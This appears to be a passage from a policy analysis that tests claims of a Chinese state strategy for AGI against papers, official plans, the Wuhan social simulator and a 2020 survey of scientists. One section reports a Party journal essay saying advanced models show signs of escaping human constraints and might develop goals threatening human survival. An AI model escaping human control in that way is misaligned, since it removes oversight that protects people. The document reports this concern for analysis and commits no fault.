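|---|---|---|
| Probability before the search | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of finding such a collection if the claim is true | 95% | 99% |
| Chance of finding it if the claim is false | 1% | 95% |
| Ratio of the two chances | 95 | 1.04 |
| Probability after the search | 96% | 21% |

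Each figure in the last row is the starting probability converted to odds, multiplied by the ratio and converted back to a probability. A probability of 20 per cent is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. For the research claim, 0.25 times 95 gives odds of 23.75, or a probability of 96 per cent. For the strategy claim, 0.25 times 1.04 gives odds of 0.26, or a probability of 21 per cent.

The 95 per cent in the strategy column matters most. It is the probability of finding such a collection if China had no central plan for AGI. It is high because China would still have a huge number of AI researchers who read the same journals as everyone else, need publications for their careers, and find memory and reasoning interesting. Somebody who thinks such papers would be much rarer without a plan can use a lower number. At 50 per cent, the probability of the strategy claim would rise noticeably, to 33 per cent,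 but the claim would still be less likely than not.

The papers also give little support to the funding claim. Many of them surely had state support, but so does most academic AI research in China. In the team's 2020 survey, which only 49 scientists completed, 92 per cent of the specialists in brain-inspired AI had NSFC funding, as did 79 per cent of the other AI and brain researchers. An NSFC grant is therefore little help in telling work that the state supports as a route to AGI from work that it supports as ordinary science.

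Paper counts would be better evidence of a strategy if they changed in a way that a plan would explain. Suppose the share of Chinese AI papers on these topics had doubled after 2017, while the American and European shares stayed flat. If that were three times as likely with a central plan as without one, the probability of the strategy claim would rise from 20 to 43 per cent. I would not put the ratio much higher, because scientists could produce the same rise by giving their existing work a fashionable new label, as Wang says the provincial institutes did with their grants in 2016. CSET's database also covers American and European authors, so the team could run this test with its existing search terms.

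## What official Chinese documents say about general AI, and whose intention they express

Officials sometimes put in writing why a government funds research, which research papers seldom reveal. The key document for CSET's case is the State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017, which is public. CSET wrote in its 2023 study that the plan identifies general AI as "a key to dominating world AI" and to gaining a first-mover advantage. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke hold that China's top leaders have not made AGI a national target.

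### One phrase in the 2017 plan

As Chan noted, the State Council used 通用人工智能, the Chinese term for general AI, only once in the plan. It appears in a box listing about 40 basic theory topics under eight headings, in the last topic under "big data intelligence theory". The rest of the plan slightly favours translating the term as "general-purpose AI" rather than "AGI", because the State Council elsewhere used 通用 for chips, software and technical standards, always in the everyday sense of "general-purpose" or "common". Qian thinks readers could safely take the 2017 phrase that way too.

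"First-mover advantage" (先发优势) occurs twice in the State Council's plan. In the opening paragraph, the State Council gives building "China's first-mover advantage in the development of AI", in DigiChina's translation, as one of its reasons for making the plan. Later, under the principle that technology should lead, it asks for long-term support of frontier fields and for disruptive breakthroughs in theory, methods, tools and systems, and expects this to bring the advantage sooner. Both passages are about AI as a whole, and general AI comes up only several pages later. CSET's endnote cites the entire plan without a page or quotation, so it is hard to tell which passage CSET had in mind.

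"Dominating world AI" is a strong paraphrase, but it has more support in the official text. The State Council wanted Chinese AI to reach a world-leading level by 2030 and to occupy the "commanding heights" of the technology. It also wanted China to be "the world's primary AI innovation center", in DigiChina's translation. (The word translated as "primary", 主要, can also mean "major", which is how DigiChina translated it when the State Council was describing developed countries.) These goals cover AI as a whole, including its use on farms and in courts and hospitals.

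CSET also wrote that the plan asserts the value of brain-inspired AI "as a path toward General AI", but the plan never connects brain-inspired AI with 通用人工智能, and the two are under different headings in the box. The State Council did think brain-inspired AI was about to take off. It named the field as one of three that might change the paradigm of AI research, put it first among the areas where it wanted major breakthroughs by 2030, and asked for brain-like systems capable of common-sense reasoning.

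The heading that does include 通用人工智能 describes it as "data-driven", and the main text on the same field asks for a data-driven model of cognition centred on natural-language understanding. The State Council was not planning ChatGPT in 2017, but this description is much closer to an LLM than to a simulation of neurons. If the State Council did mean AGI, it named the approach that Hannas and colleagues think American companies depend on too heavily.

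CSET is wrong that the plan names general AI as a key to leadership, but it could fairly have said that the State Council hoped AI would become much more general. The 2023 study treats "AGI" as another name for broadly capable AI, and several of the plan's aims fit that description. The State Council wanted a breakthrough by 2025 in AI that learns autonomously. It also wanted machine learning with "strong generalization capabilities", and hybrid systems of people and machines that think as well as humans or better.

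The parts of the plan that would make officials act all concern AI as a whole, and none sets up an office, a sum of money or a deadline specifically for general AI. The State Council wanted the core AI industry to exceed 400 billion yuan by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. These figures are targets for the industry's size, not budgets. The State Council told agencies to make full use of existing funds and let the market lead. It put an office in the science ministry in charge of carrying out the plan and ordered annual and mid-term reviews.

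Two other passages fit poorly with the claim that the leadership had a strategy for AGI. The State Council gave companies the main role in choosing technical routes, which suggests it had not already picked one, and it asked the NSFC to support free exploration by scientists. Brain-inspired computing is also not among the five fields of theory listed for the plan's flagship research project. The State Council left it to the separate national project on brain science, which shows real support but also had medical aims.

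### When a plan is evidence of intention

Plans can be tested in the same way as the research papers above, by asking how likely the document would be if the leadership had no particular interest in AGI. A single line in a long list would still be very likely, because an extra topic has no downside for the drafters and an omission may annoy an influential professor. The 2017 box also lists the quantum modes of human cognition, and nobody has taken that as evidence of a Chinese strategy on the subject.

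Local plans often add little evidence of what Beijing intends. *China's AI Ambitions*, a notice for a European Chamber event, says that a top-level plan guarantees nothing, but that State Council papers tend to mobilise local governments and companies quickly. Chongqing's city government (2026) states in *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）*, its AI plan for 2026 to 2030, that it drew the plan up in accordance with national ones. It wants more than 90 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2030, the same figure that the State Council had set for the whole country a year earlier. If thirty cities do this, an analyst who treats each plan as separate evidence is counting one central decision thirty times. Zeng found that provinces also put a national label on projects they already had, and those plans show what the provinces wanted but reveal little about Beijing.

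Scientists' proposals are similarly hard to interpret. Laboratories adopt whatever phrase is in favour, as Qian found with the "AI+" programme, so a proposal's wording is good evidence of what the applicants thought the funder wanted to hear. The applicants may have wanted to do something else, and the funder may have had something else in mind.

A plan is much better evidence of intention when somebody has to give something up to carry it out. An official who commits a budget to it cannot spend that money on anything else, and an agency with a deadline can miss it. Repetition of a plan's goals also counts if it comes from a higher body, since the Politburo has less reason than a city to copy another body's list. The 2017 plan passes this test as a plan to build an AI industry. Within months, the industry ministry issued a three-year action plan, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) describes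 as one of several documents that filled in the details, with concrete metrics for measuring progress.

The best official evidence of this kind for general AI is the National Key Laboratory of General Artificial Intelligence. CSET reports that BIGAI became its host in October 2022, when it was the only such laboratory in China. A year earlier, the city of Beijing had announced a "General Artificial Intelligence Innovation Park" in Haidian, due for completion in 2024. Both need staff, land and money. Translation is not an issue here, because BIGAI's director, Zhu Songchun, has explained what he means by general AI. The laboratory's national status supports the funding claim better than any sentence in the 2017 plan does. But it is a single laboratory, and a central government official could have approved it as one bet among many.

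### From the Politburo's sentence to the AI+ programme

Later official texts vary widely in authority and in what they commit anyone to do. In the table, "general AI" is the translation of 通用人工智能.

| Date | Who | Words on general AI | Commitment to general AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council | "Data-driven" models and theories of general AI, as one research topic | None |
| April 2023 | Politburo | Attention to the development of general AI | None |
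| May 2023 | City of Beijing | "Exploring new paths" to general AI | A city programme, mostly for large models |
| March 2024 | Wu Zhaohui | A remark in favour of many routes | None |
| January 2025 | NSFC | "Generalizable" AI methods | Grants, but for methods that generalise |
| August 2025 | State Council | None in the passages that Johnson quotes | Milestones for the use of AI |
| October 2025 | Central Committee | None linked to embodied AI or BCIs | None |
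| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | "Explore" development paths for general AI | None in the sentence |

The Politburo's sentence of April 2023 is the most authoritative official use of the term "general AI", but it is extremely short and names no agency to act on it. It came five months after the release of ChatGPT, so the leaders probably had LLMs in mind, and if so, they became interested in general AI the same way everyone else did.

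Beijing's measures followed within a month. The city can hardly have devised the whole programme in response to the Politburo in that time, and it had helped to found BIGAI three years earlier. Item 11, on "new paths" through embodied and brain-inspired systems, probably expresses what scientists in Beijing already wanted. Johnson calls the measures the first systematic local policy to treat AGI as an achievable objective. They also covered shared computing power, open training data, and uses in medicine, finance and self-driving cars. Anhui, which had its own three-year plan for general AI, used the label for an even more ordinary purpose, offering subsidies, some worth millions, to winners of its general AI competition who set up their projects locally.

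In March 2024 Wu Zhaohui said that China should pursue general AI by many routes, which is the closest any senior official has come to CSET's thesis. He may have been announcing policy, or he may have been promoting his old field, since he had been talking about joining brains to machines before he became a vice-minister of science. The remark is worth following up to see whether a funding body repeats it.

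The NSFC has money to award, and its January 2025 call is a real commitment by a national agency, but its title refers to AI methods that are explainable and generalizable (可解释、可通用). The State Council had named almost the same pair of qualities in 2017, when it set "high explainability" and "strong generalization" as a goal for advanced machine learning. The return of a central government goal more than seven years later, with grants attached, is strong evidence of an intention to make machine learning easier to explain and more widely applicable. Parts of the call on embodied agents and brain-inspired methods go further, and a scientist who wants AGI could certainly apply.

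Commentators disagree most sharply over the State Council's AI+ opinions of August 2025. Johnson takes them as confirmation that the leadership treats AGI as a goal, while others take the AI+ programme as evidence that it does not. Di Dongsheng, a Chinese scholar of international political economy, contrasts China's pragmatic "AI plus" path with speculative breakthroughs towards AGI. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS is more cautious, writing in her introduction to an English version of his essay that the leadership "so far seems" to favour adoption.

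| In the State Council's opinions | As a plan for AGI (Johnson) | As a plan for using AI |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-native enterprises" | Companies whose way of working has its roots in general intelligence | Companies organised around AI tools that they can already buy |
| Foundation models for science | Breakthroughs at the frontier | Better tools for chemists and biologists |
| AI devices and agents | "Applied AGI" as a benchmark of modernisation | Products to get into homes and offices |
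| Milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035 | "AGI-linked targets" | Targets for adoption, such as the 90 per cent that Chongqing copied |

Johnson supplies the connection with AGI himself in every row. None of the phrases he quotes from the opinions contains 通用人工智能, and he would very likely have included one that did. The officials who drafted the opinions had no reason to avoid the term, since the Politburo had used it two years earlier and cities were putting it in the titles of their programmes. They may have wanted AGI and seen no need to mention it, but in that case the opinions are not evidence either way.

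Johnson's other central document from that summer comes from a June 2025 meeting at which the industry ministry asked for coordinated development of 通用大模型 (general large models) and models for particular industries. A general large model is one that can do many tasks, as opposed to one built for an industry such as steelmaking, so the request is weak evidence for Johnson's conclusion that AGI had entered the "operating system" of industrial strategy.

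The sceptics are more convincing about the purpose of the AI+ opinions, but a programme for spreading AI does not rule out Beijing also wanting AGI. According to Qian, Gong Ke, who heads an institute for research on China's new-generation AI strategy, thinks getting AI to everyone matters more to China than the grand narrative of AGI. That view leaves room for some AGI research.

### The five-year plan of 2026

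In October 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee adopted its recommendations for the next five-year plan, which name brain-computer interfaces and embodied AI as future sources of economic growth, along with quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion power, and 6G. A mention there is about as much official recognition as a technology can get in China. But the list includes technologies unrelated to AGI, such as hydrogen power, which suggests that the Committee included the two fields as industrial policy.

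General AI appears in the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030), which China published in March 2026 and Qian quoted in ChinaTalk. The sentence is "鼓励多模态、智能体、具身智能、群体智能等技术创新，探索通用人工智能发展路径". Under the plan, the government will encourage innovation in multimodal AI (which handles images and sound as well as text), agents, embodied AI, swarm intelligence and other technologies, and will "explore" development paths for general AI.

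Qian argues, with good reason, that 通用人工智能 does mean AGI this time. The document's next sentence is about 通用大模型, the general large models from the industry ministry's meeting. The drafters would not have needed two terms for today's chatbots, so they evidently thought of general AI as something else. This also counts against Johnson, who had treated the ministry's interest in general large models as an interest in AGI.

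CSET can now cite a national plan that mentions general AI as something to work towards, which it could not honestly do with the 2017 plan. The Politburo had already used the term in 2023, and its repetition at the top level makes it hard to maintain that Beijing has no interest in AGI. But the interest is slight. The plan uses the verb "explore", which suits things that may not work out, and gives no agency, sum or date for the work on general AI. The LessWrong post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* points out that the subject got less than half a sentence in 140 pages, and Qian notes that it is missing from the executive summary. In NPC Observer's copy of the plan, the chapters on science and digital technology have titles about original innovation, talent, computing power and data, but none about general AI.

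The national list also only partly supports CSET's thesis about the routes to general AI, because it names embodied AI but not brain-inspired AI or brain-computer interfaces. Shanghai's April 2025 list of general AI subfields does include brain-inspired intelligence. The national list ends with "and other technologies", so its drafters did not rule out brain-inspired AI, but they evidently did not consider it one of the four technologies most worth naming.

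Qian thinks the sentence reflects scientists' language that had reached the top leadership. She points to a 2025 speech on AGI in which Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University connected swarms of agents with collective intelligence, and to a 2024 proposal by Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory to combine general and specialised models. Both ideas have close counterparts in the five-year plan, but they also have counterparts in earlier official texts, from which the drafters could have taken them. Swarm intelligence (群体智能) was a main heading of the State Council's 2017 plan, and the industry ministry was already pairing general models with industry models in June 2025.

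The clause about exploring paths to general AI has no obvious predecessor in a national plan. The closest wording is in item 11 of Beijing's measures, which also mentions "exploring" paths to general AI. This would fit Qian's account of a movement from below, in which scientists persuade a city and the central government later adopts a milder version. It would also fit a central official reading about OpenAI and adding the clause to be safe. Telling the two explanations apart depends on whether a ministry follows up with a programme for general AI that has a budget and named institutions, as the industry ministry did for AI more broadly after 2017.

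### An intelligence explosion in the Party's journal

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on global AI governance under the name Qing Yuan. According to the essay, the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival.

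jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports the assessment of Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment. Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to have appeared in so authoritative an outlet. jacquesthibs adds some reasons for caution. Some people may read the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 in the looser sense of a burst of progress.

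Two months earlier, the official tone had been calmer. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reported that Chinese policymakers generally saw AI as powerful but governable. When the heads of American laboratories called for slower development that September, *China Daily* described the appeal as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. But The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that loss of control had already featured in official frameworks in September 2024 and September 2025.

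In a July 2026 speech, published in English in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Xi Jinping had also called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI "always remains under human control". The *Qiushi* essay repeats this passage almost word for word, which is strong evidence that the leadership itself is concerned about control. There is weaker evidence that the essay's remarks on an intelligence explosion express the leadership's view, because they go beyond the words it repeats from Xi.

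The warning is one sentence in a long essay. Much more of the essay is about deepfakes, attacks on power and water systems, poor countries' lack of computing power, and export controls by "individual countries", a common way of referring to the United States. Qing Yuan wants governments to leave industry reasonable room to experiment, and does not ask anyone to slow down.

Still, the central leadership's attention to very advanced AI has plainly grown since 2017, when the State Council's long-term worry was AI's effect on social ethics. A leadership that takes an intelligence explosion seriously can no longer think of AI only as a kind of electricity, as Chan suggests Chinese officials do. It might try to develop such AI first, hold back its own laboratories or negotiate with Washington. The essay recommends only negotiation, starting with uncontroversial subjects such as disaster relief.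 It does not favour any particular kind of research. Qing Yuan never uses the term 通用人工智能 or mentions brain-inspired AI, and brings up embodied AI only as one of several fields whose rapid progress keeps creating new risks.

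## Wuhan as a test of whether the effort is coordinated

National plans mention general AI too briefly to show whether anyone is coordinating the work. Wuhan is a better place to look because two of China's largest AGI research groups operate there side by side. In May 2025, Hannas and colleagues argued that the city, about 700 miles from Beijing, is the test site for an alternative route to AGI, and that the central government will extend it nationwide if the trial succeeds.

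They describe two projects. The first began in May 2021, when CASIA, Huawei and the East Lake High-tech Development Zone announced a "Wuhan General Artificial Intelligence Platform". A new AI computing centre in the zone started up the same month with a capacity of 100 petaflops (one petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second), which had grown to 400 by September 2024. CASIA also leads an institute there, Wuhan AI Research, which opened in December 2021 with plans for 200 researchers. The project's immediate aim was to bring AI into the city's factories, laboratories and businesses.

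The second project is a "large-scale social simulator", software that imitates a city and the people in it. In November 2022 Peking University set up the PKU-Wuhan Institute for Artificial Intelligence in the same zone, with Zhu Songchun of BIGAI as its chief scientist. Its task was to build the simulator, and version 1.0 came out in October 2024.

Hannas and colleagues believe the two projects have become one. In their account, AI learns from its use in Wuhan's industry, commerce and daily life, and the city uses it more as it improves, until AGI emerges. The state also gains a means of supervising the population.

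### How the simulator is meant to work

The developers built a virtual copy of the East Lake zone using records on its 1.18 million residents, with identifying details removed, according to *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* (北京大学武汉人工智能研究院, 2025), the PKU-Wuhan institute's repost of a feature from the journal *Science*. The copy covers about 200 square miles and includes homes, companies and public facilities.

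They then filled it with agents, programs that perceive their surroundings, decide and act. The agents represent citizens, organisations such as schools and firms, and government bodies. Each has a way of thinking, an ability to perceive and act, and a set of motives or values, which Zhu calls C, U and V respectively. A simulated commuter whose values rank punctuality above money, for example, would take a taxi when the metro breaks down.

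Once the agents interact, larger patterns can form that nobody programmed, such as traffic jams or new businesses. Officials who want to move a bus route could run the virtual city with the old route and the new one, compare how long people take to reach a hospital, and repeat the experiment as often as they like. Zhu presents the simulator as a laboratory for social science because nobody can rerun a real city.

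Zhu has also proposed using it for "early warning" and for monitoring population flows. He denies that it is a "city brain", a Chinese term for software that helps run a city using its pooled data, and calls it a general-purpose agent on the scale of a society. Hannas and colleagues think he is playing down the connection. The uses he lists would suit either kind of system.

### What it would take to get AGI from a simulated city

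A simulator can be very useful without becoming any more intelligent. Traffic engineers can run the same model thousands of times, and it will know no more about traffic at the end. For the Wuhan simulator to lead to AGI, at least four further things would have to be true:

- The agents change through experience and keep what they learn from one run to the next.
- The simulated people behave like real ones even in new situations. Otherwise the agents become experts on a fictional town.
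- The city reports the results of its real decisions, so that the developers can correct the simulator's mistakes.
- What the agents learn carries over to tasks that have nothing to do with running a city.

The second condition is a problem for everyone in this field. *AI开始预测人类* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), describes two American companies that simulate people for market research: Simile, worth about $2 billion, and Aaru, worth almost $1 billion. Aaru wrongly predicted the 2024 US election. According to the article, the field has no common standard of accuracy, and reproducing the past is not the same as predicting the future. In its own account, the PKU-Wuhan institute reports no test of the simulator's forecasts against real events.

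The third condition would make learning slow, since a city makes few major decisions a year and the outcome of each can be observed only once. On the fourth, Hannas and colleagues argue that the developers want data from the whole of human activity, which would be a far broader education than a factory robot gets. But the agents can learn only from the parts of city life that somebody has recorded and modelled, so they would learn nothing about medicine from a virtual hospital built to study patient flows.

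### Plans, buildings and results

The evidence in the Wuhan report comes from several kinds of source, and most of what it says about AGI is intention.

| Kind of source | Intention | Something built | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute websites and a brochure | To serve "the whole country"; to move from simulating a city to simulating a civilisation | Two institutes | None |
| Local newspapers and government sites | The 2021 plan for a general AI platform | The computing centre; version 3.0 of CASIA's large model | About 300 companies served and more than 200 AI "solutions" |
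| Forum speeches and interviews | To forecast the effects of policies and monitor population flows | Version 1.0 of the simulator | None |
| Recruitment notices | To develop human-like embodied AI at Fudan University in Shanghai | None | None |
| NSFC funding call | To make simulations with many agents more realistic | None | None |

The buildings and computers are real, and there is little reason to doubt that a first version of the simulator exists. The results all concern customers. The report also cites 995 "AI enterprises" in Wuhan in 2023, which is the number of companies that use AI services. None of these figures is evidence that any system in the city has become more general, and any large city with a new computing centre could produce similar figures.

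Local figures also need to be read with care. Hannas and colleagues report a projection that Wuhan's computing capacity would reach 30,000 petaflops in 2025. But GMT8 Press' *Wuhan initiates construction of a super large-scale AI city* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the city hoped to exceed 15,000 petaflops by 2028. The two figures may count different machines. The first may also cover all of Hubei province, since the headline cited in Hannas and colleagues' endnote is about the province.

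The national funding call matters most to the question of coordination because the other sources in the table are institutes, universities, local authorities and local media. According to the report, the NSFC's January 2025 call "confirmed" state backing for the social simulator. The quoted section is for research on simulated scenes "driven by physical principles" and on ways to check that the data are credible. It does not mention Wuhan or social governance, and a team that trains robots in virtual warehouses could also apply. A grant to the PKU-Wuhan institute under this call would confirm national backing, but the report does not mention one.

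### Are the two projects connected?

Hannas and colleagues have to explain how a plan to modernise industry became a plan to govern a city with AGI. They note that BIGAI opened in September 2020 and was still advertising for staff in early 2021, so CASIA and its partners had probably begun planning their platform before BIGAI existed. They conclude that the rise of BIGAI and Zhu's influence "almost certainly catalyzed" the later change.

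This is an inference, and its endnote cites only the team's earlier profile of BIGAI. The report documents no agreement between the two institutes, no shared budget or staff, and no order from a higher authority. It also assumes the point in dispute, that a single plan changed direction. The simpler possibility is that CASIA continued with its industrial platform and a different institute arrived 18 months later to build something else.

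The report's other link between the two efforts is an October 2024 forum on AGI, industry and social governance, where it says they "came together". The PKU-Wuhan institute hosted the forum, and Zhu presented the simulator. The report does not name any participant from CASIA, so its evidence for a merger is the forum's title, and conference titles that combine industry, data and governance are common in Chinese cities.

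CASIA's work in Wuhan is also much closer to the American approach than the report's subtitle, *China's Alternative Springboard to Artificial General Intelligence*, suggests. Its main project is Zidong Taichu, a large multimodal model that CASIA developed with Huawei and Wuhan AI Research. The first version appeared in 2021, and by November 2024 the developers had reached version 3.0, which they said had 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). They planned to run the large model in the cloud and smaller ones on users' devices, as many companies do.

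Hannas and colleagues know this, and call it CASIA's "evolvable" large model. That word and the phrase "open and complex environments" come from the website of CASIA's research centre for the model. Hannas and colleagues argue that these features distinguish the Wuhan effort from Western models that learn from fixed data, but the centre was describing a goal. It would be an important difference if Zidong Taichu kept learning from factories and hospitals after its release, but the report gives no evidence that it does.

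The simulation half is also less separate from large models than it looks. The report cites "continued algorithmic development of the social simulator" at Tsinghua University as a sign that Wuhan is the forerunner of a national effort. The Tsinghua system is AgentSociety, and *AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and Zhang, 2026) describes it as a simulation with LLM-driven agents. Tsinghua researchers helped with the Wuhan simulator, according to the PKU-Wuhan institute, so the teams may have shared ideas. But the Wuhan simulator's builders present it as fundamentally different from LLMs, so AgentSociety, which runs on them, is hardly its next version. *Large-Scale Social Simulators* (2026), a Chinese review that uses AgentSociety as its main example, describes the whole field as moving from handwritten rules to LLMs.

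### A national trial of social governance

The simulator has a connection to the central government, which the Wuhan report mentions only in an endnote. The endnote says a "new entity", a national base for experiments in intelligent social governance, backed the 2024 forum. The base was not very new. China Daily's *OVC recognized as new intelligent social governance pilot zone* (December 2021) reported that the East Lake zone had gained national pilot status, almost a year before the PKU-Wuhan institute opened.

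East Lake was one of several such sites. Dalian University of Technology's *Key Laboratories* describes a base in Dalian, established in August 2021, that the university runs with the city's civil affairs bureau. Eight ministries and commissions, including the national internet regulator, approved it. So central bodies did coordinate a programme that includes Wuhan, and it was about using technology to run communities.

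General AI seems to have been added at the local level. In April 2023 the East Lake authorities and Zhu's institute agreed to build the Wuhan base together. China Daily's *OVC works with Peking University on intelligent social governance* (2023) reported that the action plan they issued that day featured general AI and social simulation, with 31 major tasks to begin by the end of 2027. The order of events suggests that the central government wanted better-run cities and that Zhu offered AGI as a way to get them, though the ministries may have welcomed the addition.

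This is good evidence for a national pilot in social governance but weak evidence for one in AGI. It also makes the Wuhan report's warning about surveillance more plausible than its forecast about AGI, since a government can use a simulator to anticipate unrest even if the software never becomes generally intelligent.

The report's evidence for a planned national rollout is weaker. It quotes the slogan "based in Wuhan, radiating to Hubei, and serving the whole country" from the website of Wuhan AI Research. This is a stock phrase in Chinese institutional writing, and the institute works on the large model and did not build the simulator. The report also refers to the Beijing government's "plan to deploy the system elsewhere" but cites no central government document containing such a plan.

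Hannas and colleagues add that national programmes have started in Wuhan at least twice before. One of their examples supports this, since China's network of innovation centres for new technology companies began there in 1987. The other is Wuhan's East Lake zone, but according to their own endnote it was the country's second "innovation demonstration zone", after one in Beijing.

### What has happened since

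No independent reporting, in Chinese or English, appears to cover what the simulator has achieved since its release. The fullest account is the PKU-Wuhan institute's repost of September 2025. The only outsider it quotes is Lü Peng, who leads an Asian association for social simulation and is a partner in the project. By then the simulator was still at the "community and city level" and covered one urban area. The institute hoped to extend it to whole civilisations and to open it to researchers abroad. The account does not mention any decision that Wuhan officials made because of the simulator.

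Visitors to a trade fair in July 2025 could try another of the institute's products, a virtual-reality tour of ten thousand years of Chinese civilisation. Science and Technology Daily's *A VR Journey Across Ten Millennia of Chinese Civilization* (2025) reports that it drew large crowds. That autumn a team from Peking University came to Wuhan to "summarize and refine" an "Optics Valley Model" of AI governance, according to iGCU's *Professor Wang Dong’s Research Team Conducts Survey in Wuhan* (2025). The team's task suggests that somebody wanted a model other places could copy.

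The city's own plans since then look like industrial policy. China Daily's *Wuhan's full-fledged AI industrial chain takes shape* (2024) listed AI as one of Wuhan's six emerging industries. In its February 2026 programme, the city promises 225 AI products within three years for industry, services, education, culture and tourism, healthcare and urban renewal.

Wuhan AI Research has meanwhile started work on its own simulator, for river basins. Its partner is Wuhan University, according to the university's *WHU and Wuhan AI Research launch AI-enhanced watershed simulator studio* (2025), rather than the institute in the same zone that had spent three years building a simulated city. Wuhan University has the water experts, so this is only weak evidence that the two institutes work separately.

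Hannas and colleagues predicted that the Wuhan approach would spread to other cities. The best test of that forecast came in October 2026, when something very like the Wuhan approach appeared in Chongqing, another huge inland city. The Chongqing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which Zhu chairs, launched a platform called Mingjing ("bright mirror") for building, training and testing agents. Hualong Net's *“明镜”何以反哺超大城市治理？* (2026) describes one part of it as a city-level "digital sand table", on which officials could simulate the evacuation of a stadium or the public's reaction to a new policy.

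How it spread is less clear. Chongqing Daily's *在重庆，触摸通用人工智能的未来* (2026) mentions neither Wuhan nor an order from the central government in its long account of the launch. It connects Mingjing with the city's Digital Chongqing programme and ends by presenting Chongqing's experience as a model for the rest of China. A local learned society organised the launch conference, according to Upstream News' *通用人工智能大会在重庆开幕* (2026). The omission of Wuhan means little, because a Chongqing newspaper has an obvious reason not to credit a rival city. But one would expect a ministry to claim credit for a national rollout.

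Chongqing also has results, reported by the system's promoters. In one crowded district, the share of residents' requests that the system covers reportedly rose from 35 to 82 per cent, and the number of people a neighbourhood worker can serve closely rose from about 50 to more than 500. These figures are for AI assistants that help the workers sort requests and spot disputes early. Other figures from the launch, such as a fall in accidents caused by road rage, are only expectations, and none of the figures concerns the sand table.

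Other places are building their own systems. According to 环球网's *北京大学城市治理研究院发布城市治理大模型UGGPT* (2026), a different Peking University institute and the Party committee for law and order in Cao county, Shandong, launched an AI system for local government called UGGPT in May 2026, and its developers also say other cities can adopt it. These systems more likely come from universities selling similar products to local governments that all want to look advanced than from a central planner running competing trials on purpose.

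Zhu is the main link between Beijing, Wuhan and Chongqing. According to *AI proposals at Two Sessions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he proposed to China's national political advisory body that the country raise AGI to the status of "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the Mao-era programme that produced nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite. He probably would not have asked if AGI already had that status. Most likely, an ambitious scientist found a local government willing to host his project within a national programme that had other aims, while CASIA built a large model nearby. The development zone's authorities chose to back an institute that openly seeks AGI, which supports the funding claim at that local level but not the strategy claim, which would require a central body with authority over both institutes.

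## Brain-computer interfaces and robots as routes to AGI, or as medical and industrial policy

Wuhan's authorities backed an institute that openly seeks AGI, but most Chinese teams building brain implants and robots promise their funders more ordinary results, such as restoring movement to paralysed patients or reducing factories' need for workers. CSET's analysts think the Chinese state also regards both technologies as routes to AGI. One grant can serve several purposes, so the test for each field is whether the state funds anything that medical, industrial or defence goals would not explain.

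### Two ways from the brain to AGI

Brain science might lead to AGI through software that copies how brains compute, or through a BCI that lets a person and a computer think together. In 2024 Hannas and colleagues wrote that human intentions could drive "an increasingly capable synthesis" of the two, which might one day build on itself to become a form of general intelligence. They expect BCIs to have practical uses well before then.

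A partnership of this kind depends on how much information can pass between brain and machine. Engineers measure this in bits, and one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options. Hannas and colleagues cite a Chinese review of advances in 2017, which reported that the fastest system with electrodes on the scalp reached 6.3 bits a second. A typist who presses 200 keys a minute, choosing among about 30, sends roughly 16 bits a second. Scalp systems have improved, but in 2024 Max Riesenhuber, the CSET team's neuroscientist, still called flying drones with them a gimmick, because people do it better by hand.

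Implants carry far more information. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China Moves Ahead with Research into Brain-computer Interfaces* (2025) describes a man who had lost all four limbs and received an implant in March 2025. Within three weeks he could play chess and racing games by thought, almost as fast as other people can with a touchpad. The result is wonderful for him, but it restores an ability most people already have and is a long way from a shared mind.

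Imitating the brain requires a good understanding of its circuits, and the Chinese projects have aimed at partial maps. The academy began a brain atlas project in 2012, whose leaders wrote that they meant to describe how particular groups of nerve cells work together, not every connection. Such a map might suggest better designs for AI, but nobody could run it as a copy of a brain. Christof Koch of the Allen Institute, an American brain research centre, told Hannas and colleagues in 2020 that the project had so far produced only modest scientific insights.

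Even the computing side of brain mapping has uses unrelated to AGI. Jennifer Wang, the 2020 report's expert, pointed out that programs that trace a nerve fibre through thousands of images could also help analyse satellite and surveillance pictures.

### What 49 scientists expected in 2020

CSET's survey is the most direct evidence that Chinese scientists expect AGI to come from brain research. Hannas and colleagues ran it online from 5 January to 4 March 2020, with 42 questions that they wrote in English and translated into Chinese. They invited 390 specialists in brain-inspired AI and 452 other researchers in AI or neuroscience. Only 24 specialists and 25 of the others completed it, a response rate of 5.8 per cent. The survey coincided with the Spring Festival holiday and the Covid-19 outbreak, which probably lowered the response rate.

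They asked whether brain-inspired AI research would lead to AGI, "meaning human-equivalent intelligence or better", and respondents could answer that they did not know. Twenty of the specialists (83 per cent) and 16 of the others (64 per cent) said yes. With so few replies, the true share among specialists could plausibly be from about 64 to 93 per cent, even if those who replied were a random selection. They probably weren't, because people who believe in brain-inspired AI have more reason to answer 42 questions about it.

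Most of these scientists expected brain-inspired AI to lead to AGI one day, but when asked what it amounted to, only 35 per cent called it transformational. Another 39 per cent called it a normal progression of AI research, and 27 per cent called it one of many parallel approaches.

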